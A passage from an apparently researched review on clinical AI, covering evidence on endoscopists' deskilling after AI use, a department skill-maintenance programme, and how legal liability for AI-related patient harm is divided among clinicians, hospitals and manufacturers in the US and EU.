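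Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

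Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

### Did the Polish doctors lose skill?

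More than the software changed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers could not check the second possibility because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

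*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. That is reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

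The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, also lower than the 28.4% they found before they had AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but if AI helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have gone up. Either something else changed, or the doctors had become less attentive even when the software was on.

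The fall happened within a few months, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. But they are equally unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers' explanation is closer to a loss of attention, in which doctors who get used to help become less motivated and focused without it. If that is right, the doctors might recover quickly once they know about the problem, whereas a real loss of skill would require retraining. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers call the study "hypothesis-generating".

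### Later evidence, and where it is missing

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it, but the first and last rates were about the same once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

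The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. The figures for experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with a true fall of up to about 5 points, and the Polish figures with a fall as small as 1.6 points, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be temporary. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

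A Japanese study is some evidence against that explanation. In Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and detection without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part and that those with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

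Evidence on whether training with AI keeps doctors from acquiring the skill is also mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good trainee could account for much of the gap, however many patients each doctor examined.

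Results outside medicine are less encouraging. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial of 52 software engineers in which those who used an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz about it, and the others scored 67%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help made school students worse at mathematics when they had to work without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide their learning largely avoided the harm. For trainees' skills, how they use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it.

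For most other clinical skills, the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The guide for sonographers reports no direct evidence in their field, and Velicki and colleagues say that AI has not been shown to erode manual skill in cardiac surgery. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 radiation oncology staff who used AI to plan treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted approving plans too quickly. This is reason for concern, but the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and observation and did not test anyone's skill.

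None of these studies tested clinicians who had worked with AI almost every day for many years. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### A programme for one department

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The World Medical Association nevertheless wants hospitals to maintain clinicians' skills, and a department can reasonably start before anyone has proved which method works best. Suppose 16 surgeons do colonoscopies with AI and remove gallbladders with a partly autonomous robot. Their programme might have five parts:

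| Part | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Time, and possibly some missed adenomas | Surgeons choose easy patients for it or turn the AI back on |
| Tests of unaided performance | Building the tests and taking surgeons off the rota | Scores fall, or nobody acts on a low score |
| Simulated wrong outputs and outages | Simulator and staff time | Everyone passes because they know what is coming |
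| Practice at converting to open surgery | Laboratory time and experienced teachers | Conversions take longer, or the same two surgeons do them all |
| A plan for downtime | Spare staff or postponed work | In a drill, nobody knows which patients come first |

Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice. A surgeon who does 500 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them without AI, would do 50 unaided. A meta-analysis cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so about four of those 50 patients might leave with an adenoma that she would have found with AI. The true number may be much lower, since AI made no significant difference to experienced doctors in Norway. Radiologists can practice unaided without losing the AI's help by reading a scan before they look at the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance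 on Radiologist Performance* found that reading in this order took about 78 seconds longer per chest CT scan, although the increase was not statistically significant.

Fifty unaided examinations a year give a surgeon enough practice but are too few to measure her detection rate reliably. If her true rate is 28%, chance alone could move her result by about 12 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, the department would need roughly 820 unaided examinations before AI and 820 after. Its 16 surgeons would together do 800 a year, so it could monitor the group this way but not each surgeon. To test individuals, it could use recorded examinations with known answers, including some with no adenoma, since a surgeon who often reports polyps that aren't there is also unsafe. It should run the first test before it introduces AI, or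 it will have nothing to compare later scores with. Trainees should have to pass the test before they work independently.

Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI. Rising agreement is a warning sign if the AI has not become more accurate.

**Simulated failures.** The simulator might label the wrong duct, show another patient's scan or freeze just before a clip closes. Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, each followed by a discussion of what happened. They report that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years. At that rate, the 16 surgeons would need 256 hours a year, or 32 eight-hour days. That is a lot of time for a department with a waiting list. The department could start with a few hours per surgeon, on the failures that leave the least time to react.

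**Conversion to open surgery.** Surgeons cannot ethically open a patient's abdomen just for practice, because the patient would have a larger wound and a slower recovery. They can practise on simulators or animal tissue and take turns operating on patients who need open surgery anyway. The real operations are important because simulators don't fully reproduce the pressure of operating on a patient, as Velicki and colleagues point out. The department should record how long each surgeon takes to control the bleeding after deciding to convert.

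In the earlier example, clinicians needed 10 hours a day to review 300 outputs and would need 25 to do the same work without AI. If the system fails and no extra staff are available, they can handle only 120 of the 300 cases in those 10 hours. The hospital's downtime plan should therefore specify which 180 can wait, who decides, and whom the hospital can call in. Even a skilled team cannot work safely without AI if the hospital has cut staffing to the level that AI made possible.

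### Which skills may lapse

Maintaining every old skill would be wasteful, and medicine has given some up before. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

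In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilot. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to remove. They consider the shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading, so they still want practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

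These comparisons do not show that the old skill no longer matters. Airlines still make pilots practise because autopilot can fail in the air. Chehade's younger colleagues could do without open surgery in many cases, though not all, because surgeons had developed another way to treat the complications. Before that, patients presumably depended on older surgeons who could still perform open surgery.

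A department could estimate the risk of letting a skill lapse with a simple formula:

patients left without help per year = cases × chance that a case needs the old skill × chance that nobody with the skill arrives in time

Suppose the department removes 1,000 gallbladders a year and 0.5% of the operations, or five a year, require conversion to open surgery. Each of the 16 surgeons would do one conversion about every three years, which is too few to stay in practice. The department could instead keep four surgeons fully trained and always have one on call. If that surgeon failed to arrive in time on 5% of occasions, one patient every four years would need an open operation that nobody present could do. That is hard to accept when the patient may be bleeding to death. If only 1 in 10,000 operations needed conversion, a patient would be left without a capable surgeon about once in 200 years.

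The formula assumes that failures happen one at a time. If a software update stops four robots at once, one surgeon on call is not enough. A backup also has to be independent of the system it replaces, so a second AI model on the same server would not help in a power cut.

Someone must also notice when the old skill is needed. Staff can see that a robot has frozen, but a missed adenoma may go unnoticed until the patient develops cancer. A department that let its doctors lose the ability to find adenomas would need another way to catch the software's misses, such as having specialists who had kept the skill regularly check recordings.

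Clinicians should usually keep the ability to judge a result even if they lose the ability to produce it. An oncologist can safely stop working out carboplatin doses by hand if calculators are always available, but she still has to see at once that 4,250 mg is ten times too much. Hospitals should also be slower to give up skills that are hard to rebuild. A doctor can relearn a dosing formula in an afternoon, but once the last surgeon who can perform open abdominal surgery retires, the department has nobody to teach it.

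## Who is responsible when a decision made with AI harms a patient

Suppose a surgical robot fails, the patient starts to bleed, and the surgeon at the console no longer knows how to open an abdomen. The family could blame the surgeon, the hospital that let her skill lapse, or the company that made the robot. In most legal systems, clinicians are liable for carelessness, hospitals for their employees and their own failings, and manufacturers for defective products. The AI cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a court has to divide responsibility among people and organisations, and the division depends heavily on what each could have done.

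### Professional, moral and legal responsibility

A clinician has a professional responsibility to practise competently, and a licensing board can discipline her even if no patient was hurt. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license physicians in the United States, issued guidance on AI. Under this guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its recommendations and should be able to explain why she followed or rejected one. Law360 quotes the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who considers the guidance consistent with the rule for decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act.

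Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, while legal responsibility mostly concerns who must compensate the patient. Regulators can also impose legal duties. For example, the American Medical Association (AMA) notes in its AI principles that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

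Someone can deserve blame for a decision without owing the patient compensation, and the reverse is also possible. A doctor who signs forty AI-written orders without reading them deserves blame, and perhaps discipline, but owes no compensation if all forty happen to be right. A manufacturer may have to compensate a patient for a defect even if nobody was careless. The World Medical Association holds that physicians have final responsibility but that legal liability is shared, which makes sense only because blame and liability can be separate.

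### Should responsibility follow control?

It seems unfair to blame someone for harm she could not have foreseen or prevented. Making her pay for it is also poor policy, because it gives the people who could have prevented the harm less reason to try. Both points support the principle that people should be responsible for what they can control.

AI makes it harder to assign responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns its own rules, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, so nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. In a hospital, the blame still usually falls on the doctor recorded as approving the output, even if she had no means of checking the system. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

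In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that responsibility stays with humans, though they accept that developers of machine learning have less direct control than earlier programmers had. People still set the goal, but the system works out its own rules, and developers can measure only how well it does on cases with known answers. Verdicchio and Perin worry that assigning some of the responsibility to the machine would let the people who built and used it escape their share.

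Verdicchio and Perin argue that responsibility does not require complete control. Nobody controls all the influences on her own decisions, yet people reasonably hold one another responsible if they have normal abilities, act in normal circumstances and could have followed the rule that applied to them. Similarly, a developer cannot predict each output of an AI system, but can test it on patients like those who will use it and warn hospitals about its weaknesses. Verdicchio and Perin therefore judge people by due diligence, meaning whether each person took the care that her role required.

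They also draw on a "principle of confidence" from criminal law, under which people who work together may rely on each other to be careful unless they have reason for doubt. A surgeon doesn't have to re-sterilise her instruments, but she may not use one that is visibly dirty. A doctor could similarly rely on a well-tested AI system for a task within its scope, but not if it classified a patient as stable while he was losing consciousness in front of her.

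Verdicchio and Perin mention that exceptional circumstances can excuse someone who fails to follow a rule. That is of limited help to the nominal reviewer, because having forty seconds for each recommendation is often a normal part of her job. It would be fairer to ask what a careful person could have found in forty seconds, and then whether the managers who set the workload were diligent.

A patient can be harmed even when the developer, hospital and doctor were all careful. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the patient still has medical bills. This is the main reason some laws make manufacturers pay without proof of fault.

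### The AI is right or wrong, and the clinician follows or overrides it

To win a negligence claim, a patient must generally prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused their injury by doing so. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances, so a wrong decision alone does not prove negligence. A careless decision that harms nobody does not support a claim either.

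| | The clinician follows the AI | The clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | No injury from the decision, so no liability | The patient may be injured. She is liable if a competent clinician would not have overridden the AI |
| **The AI is wrong** | The patient may be injured. She is liable if a competent clinician would have rejected the advice | No injury from the decision, so no liability |

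Injury can therefore arise in two of the four cases, but liability depends on whether the treatment the physician chose met the standard of care. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) splits each case according to whether the AI recommended standard care. The physician is probably liable in only two of the eight resulting scenarios: when she rejects a correct recommendation for standard care, and when she follows a wrong recommendation for nonstandard care.

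This gives physicians a poor incentive. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment to 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 10 patients and could be liable to all 10, while a doctor who gives everyone the usual treatment leaves 90 patients worse off and is probably liable to none. Price and his co-authors conclude that the law encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which is where it helps least.

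Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the view that physicians have some power over these issues. It relays advice that they learn when an algorithm is suitable and how much confidence to have in its results. Knowing this also makes a decision easier to defend.

### When using AI becomes the standard of care

If competent clinicians come to use AI routinely for a task, it becomes harder to defend a clinician who overrides a correct result, since most colleagues would have followed it. A clinician who follows a wrong result has a stronger defense than before, unless the error was obvious. One who never consulted the AI may also be negligent, just as a doctor who diagnosed a fracture without an X-ray might be today.

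Courts can find doctors negligent even when they followed their profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of her age. The decision is unusual because US courts have traditionally judged doctors by medical custom. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a definition of reasonable medical care that allows courts to look beyond custom. A patient could use it to argue that a hospital should have adopted a cheap and accurate AI system even if most hospitals had not.

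The standard of care would apply to a particular task and kind of patient. Radiologists' routine use of AI to look for bleeds in adults would be little evidence that they should trust it with a newborn. Even if a system is very accurate, the standard might require clinicians to use it and also check its output with their own judgment. A court would then need evidence of how competent clinicians check it, which few specialties have written down.

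### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and they may not reason as lawyers expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 US adults judge a physician whose treatment choice had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice.

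Participants judged the physician more leniently for accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but not for rejecting the advice when it recommended unusual care. They gave physicians some credit for following the AI as well as for providing standard care, so following it carried less legal risk than the analysis by Price and his co-authors suggests.

For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

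| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist still missed it | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alerts are false | 49% |

The difference between 56% and 50% was not statistically significant, so the AI's agreement gave the radiologist no clear protection. Her defense was much weaker when the AI disagreed with her. In the lung cancer version, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer she missed, compared with 64% when the AI had missed it too.

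A radiologist who knows this might start reporting every abnormality the AI flags, even when she is fairly sure it is wrong. Patients would then have unnecessary scans and biopsies. Making sure jurors hear how often the AI raises false alarms may be a partial remedy. This information reduced support for the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed version, but had less effect in the cancer version.

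How a radiologist uses the AI may also affect how jurors judge her. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, Bernstein and colleagues found that about 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's correct alert already available, compared with about 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the alert. Forming a view before seeing the AI's output seems to make physicians look more careful, although it did not clearly make them more accurate in the experiments on diagnosis.

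All these participants read short summaries online. They did not hear expert witnesses, argue with other jurors or see an injured patient, so the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. However, the public is inclined to hold physicians liable. In a survey by Khullar and colleagues (2021), 66% of the public thought a physician should be liable for an error in AI-assisted care, and only 33% thought the vendor should.

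### The manufacturer's liability

US manufacturers can be liable for a product that was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings, but patients who sue over clinical software face several obstacles. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the physician instead of the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims about devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Manufacturers whose AI devices reached the market through the easier clearance route generally lack that protection.

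The AI's developer can also argue that a doctor made the decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama wrongful death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The case reached the state's Supreme Court in 2023. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this case, a company could protect itself by requiring a human in the loop, even if that person can't tell when the software is wrong.

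Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are moving the other way and holding companies responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy. He added that courts still have to work out who is responsible when several companies build a system, and how to prove fault in a model that nobody can inspect.

There are too few medical rulings to say which approach will prevail. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only 51 US decisions about physical injuries linked to healthcare software, including cases about software that was not AI.

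### What courts have decided about surgical robots

The best-known US cases concern the da Vinci surgical robot. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), the robot malfunctioned during a prostate removal, and the team had to finish without it. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the patient's claim because, although the malfunction was obvious, he had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries.

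In 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed in Washington State by a surgeon performing his first unsupervised operation with the da Vinci surgical robot. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later. A jury cleared the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, but the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017). It held that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital had to decide who was qualified to use the robot.

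That reasoning suits AI well. A hospital needs to know a system's weaknesses before it can sensibly decide which wards may use it and who may supervise it, so warning only the doctor who sees the output would be too late.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who suffered nerve damage after an operation with Robodoc, a hip replacement robot that cut by itself and was a forerunner of the TSolution One. The court held that using a new method was not negligent in itself, but that doctors must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. She lost because nerve damage was a known risk and the doctors had warned her about it. The judgment concerned consent and the choice of method, so it left open how quickly a supervising surgeon must stop a robot that goes wrong.

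### The hospital's liability

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In the United States, many physicians are independent contractors, so this rule may not cover their negligence. But courts in many states can also hold a hospital liable for its own carelessness, which is called "corporate negligence".

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients. It must maintain safe facilities and equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. For AI, these duties could require a hospital to test a system locally, train the people who supervise it, monitor its results, and provide enough staff for the reviews it needs.

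Corporate negligence is therefore the part of US law that comes closest to enforcing human-in-command. If a proper check of a scan takes five minutes and a hospital gives a radiologist 200 scans to check in one shift, the hospital has scheduled more than 16 hours of work. A patient's lawyer can present that calculation to a jury without having to explain how the AI works.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

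EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI that a hospital uses over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A patient must prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by an update, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

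Patients often cannot prove what went wrong inside a complex model, so the directive makes their claims easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

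The AI Act's rules on human oversight may affect liability once they apply to medical devices. If a manufacturer sold a system that the doctor could not properly override, and this harmed a patient, the breach of those rules could help the patient prove that the system was defective.

Two further provisions limit a manufacturer's defence that a doctor made the decision. The manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless reviewer, contributed to the harm, and a contract cannot exclude that liability. A licensing agreement like the one in Alabama should therefore not defeat a patient's claim in the EU if the software was defective.

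The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older systems remain under the earlier rules. A company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to hospitals that only use a product. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for the old rules in 2011, in a case about a French hospital where a heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery. Whether clinicians and hospitals are liable depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

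### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published its own proposal for dividing liability in the United States. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the proposal splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The proposal builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026).

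The AMA argues mainly that responsibility should follow control. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its view that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, adds that under the AMA's framework, human oversight cannot make up for poor design or missing evidence.

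In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws along these lines. Bettelheim reports what it wants from each group:

- **Developers** would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- **Health systems** would be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular AI product. The same would apply to insurers and technology vendors that required it.
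- **Physicians** would have legal protection when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.

The AMA gives the example of an AI system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician cannot verify what data it used.

The framework also objects to vendor indemnification clauses, in which a hospital or medical practice promises to reimburse the vendor for claims. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the vendor and 40% to the hospital. Under a broad indemnification clause, the hospital pays its own $400,000 and reimburses the vendor's $600,000. The hospital therefore bears the whole cost, and the vendor has less reason to fix the software. A small practice may be unable to get such a clause removed, and malpractice insurance often excludes liability that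 a doctor has accepted by contract. The EU directive does not clearly solve this problem, because its ban on contractual limits protects patients, not hospitals.

The objection to these clauses is sound, but the proposed protection for physicians is harder to apply than it looks. Vendors of most decision-support software instruct physicians to use their own judgment, so a vendor could argue that any physician who accepted a wrong output did not use the product as intended. The law would have to specify what a physician must do to qualify for the protection, and the time and information she needs to do it.

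The AMA also represents physicians, who would gain from the change. A patient would be worse off if the law replaced his claim against the doctor with one against a bankrupt start-up, so the insurance requirement is essential. Other groups also defend their own interests. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI's performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that impose burdens regardless of a product's risk.

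Older AMA policy, which an AMA (2026) resolution reprints, is more specific about autonomous clinical AI. It holds that developers of such systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and should accept it, including by carrying insurance. The maker of LumineticsCore, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, already does so. Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance for its prescription-renewal system in Utah.

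### A missed bleed under three arrangements

A hypothetical case shows how these rules might work together. A 70-year-old man who takes a blood thinner falls and hits his head. An emergency department scans his brain, and the AI system calls the scan normal, missing a thin bleed along the edge of the brain. The emergency doctor sends him home, and he returns the next morning unconscious. He survives with a permanent disability. Experts later agree that most radiologists would have seen the bleed and that treatment that night would probably have prevented most of the harm.

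Under **case-by-case review**, a radiologist must approve every report before it reaches the emergency doctor. If she sees the AI's result, looks at the scan and signs "normal" when there is a bleed, she is the most likely person to be found negligent, because a competent radiologist would have seen it. The hospital pays if it employs her, and may share the blame if it gave her too little time. The manufacturer will point out that a doctor made the decision, which is a stronger defence in Alabama than it will be in the EU.

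Under **supervised autonomy**, the software releases normal reports itself while a named radiologist watches the list and can hold any report or read the scan herself. She isn't expected to read every scan, so her liability depends on whether she should have intervened in the case that led to harm. If the screen showed that the patient took a blood thinner and that the image was blurred, perhaps she should have held the report. If it showed only a name and the word "normal", she had almost no reason to. The main questions are then about the hospital, which decided what she would see and how many reports she would watch, and the manufacturer, whose software made the mistake.

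**No case review.** The software releases reports on scans it classes as normal, and a radiologist checks only a sample the following week. No radiologist was involved in the man's care, so none can have been careless with his scan. His lawyer would ask why the hospital included patients on blood thinners in this arrangement, whether it had tested the software on such patients, and whether earlier samples had revealed missed bleeds. The manufacturer would face questions about the software's design, testing and warnings.

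| Arrangement | Radiologist | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Probably the main share, for missing a visible bleed | Pays for its employee, and more if reviews were rushed | A smaller share in the US, but possibly full liability to the patient in the EU if the software was defective |
| Supervised autonomy | A share only if she ignored a warning sign or was not watching | A larger share, for how it designed the supervision | A larger share, because the software issued the report |
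| No case review | Probably none | Probably a main share if it chose the wrong patients or failed to monitor | Probably a main share if the software was defective or the warnings were inadequate |

The emergency doctor may be liable under any arrangement. He could normally rely on a radiology report, but not if the man went home confused and vomiting.

The third arrangement could also leave the patient without compensation. Suppose the software finds 95% of bleeds, as its maker promised, and the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year, of which 500 have a bleed. The software will miss 25 bleeds a year even when it works as promised, so one miss does not prove a defect. If the hospital also chose, tested and monitored the system carefully, the patient may have no claim against anyone. If a radiologist had read the scan, the patient could at least have argued that most radiologists would have seen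 the bleed.

A hospital that wants to remove case review should therefore arrange compensation in advance. It could require the manufacturer to pay for serious harm from missed bleeds without proof of a defect. If one of the 25 misses each year led to a payment of $1 million, compensation would cost $100 per scan. The hospital could compare that with the cost of having a radiologist read every scan, which would also prevent some of the injuries.

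### The records each party would need

None of these questions can be settled fairly if nobody knows what the AI displayed or who saw it. Yesil, who runs a health AI company, warns that clinical AI tools often query patient records through shared accounts. The log records that the software opened a patient's file but not which clinician was using it. The hospital may be unable to tell whether the harm came from the algorithm, a faulty connection to the records or a clinician's mistake.

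For the missed bleed, each party would need different records:

| Party | Records | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Her reading before she saw the AI's result, her final reason, what the screen showed, and the time she spent | Whether she exercised her own judgment and had any reason to doubt the result |
| Emergency doctor | The patient's symptoms, medicines and discharge advice | Whether he should have questioned a normal report |
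| Hospital | Individual log-ins, the software version, local test results, staffing, earlier misses and the approved scope of use | Whether it chose, staffed and monitored the system carefully |
| Manufacturer | Test results by type of patient, known errors, complaints, warnings and a history of updates | Whether the product was defective and whether the company knew |
| Patient | Both scans, the reports, the discharge advice and evidence of his disability | What the hospital missed, and how much harm the delay caused |

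The software version is easy to overlook. If the manufacturer updates the model a month after the fall, running the old scan through the new version will not show what the radiologist saw. The hospital should save the original output, and the manufacturer should keep every version it has released.

A log that shows a radiologist approving scans every eight seconds is strong evidence against her, and a staffing record that shows why is strong evidence against the hospital. She and the hospital therefore both have some reason to keep fewer records, so rules on retention are useful. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a patient usually has three years to sue under the new Product Liability Directive, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose the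 evidence that its radiologist did everything right.

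## Should a physician always make the final decision?

When courts divide responsibility for harm, they usually start with the physician who made the decision. Italian law requires that a physician make it, and the World Medical Association insists on the same. In August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that keeping a physician in charge of each decision may soon make some care worse. The American Medical Association (AMA) and many physicians disagree. The dispute is partly about evidence, because most comparisons between physicians and AI use simulated patients, and partly about what a final decision involves besides a correct diagnosis.

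### The argument for AI alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. Axios reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that they think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

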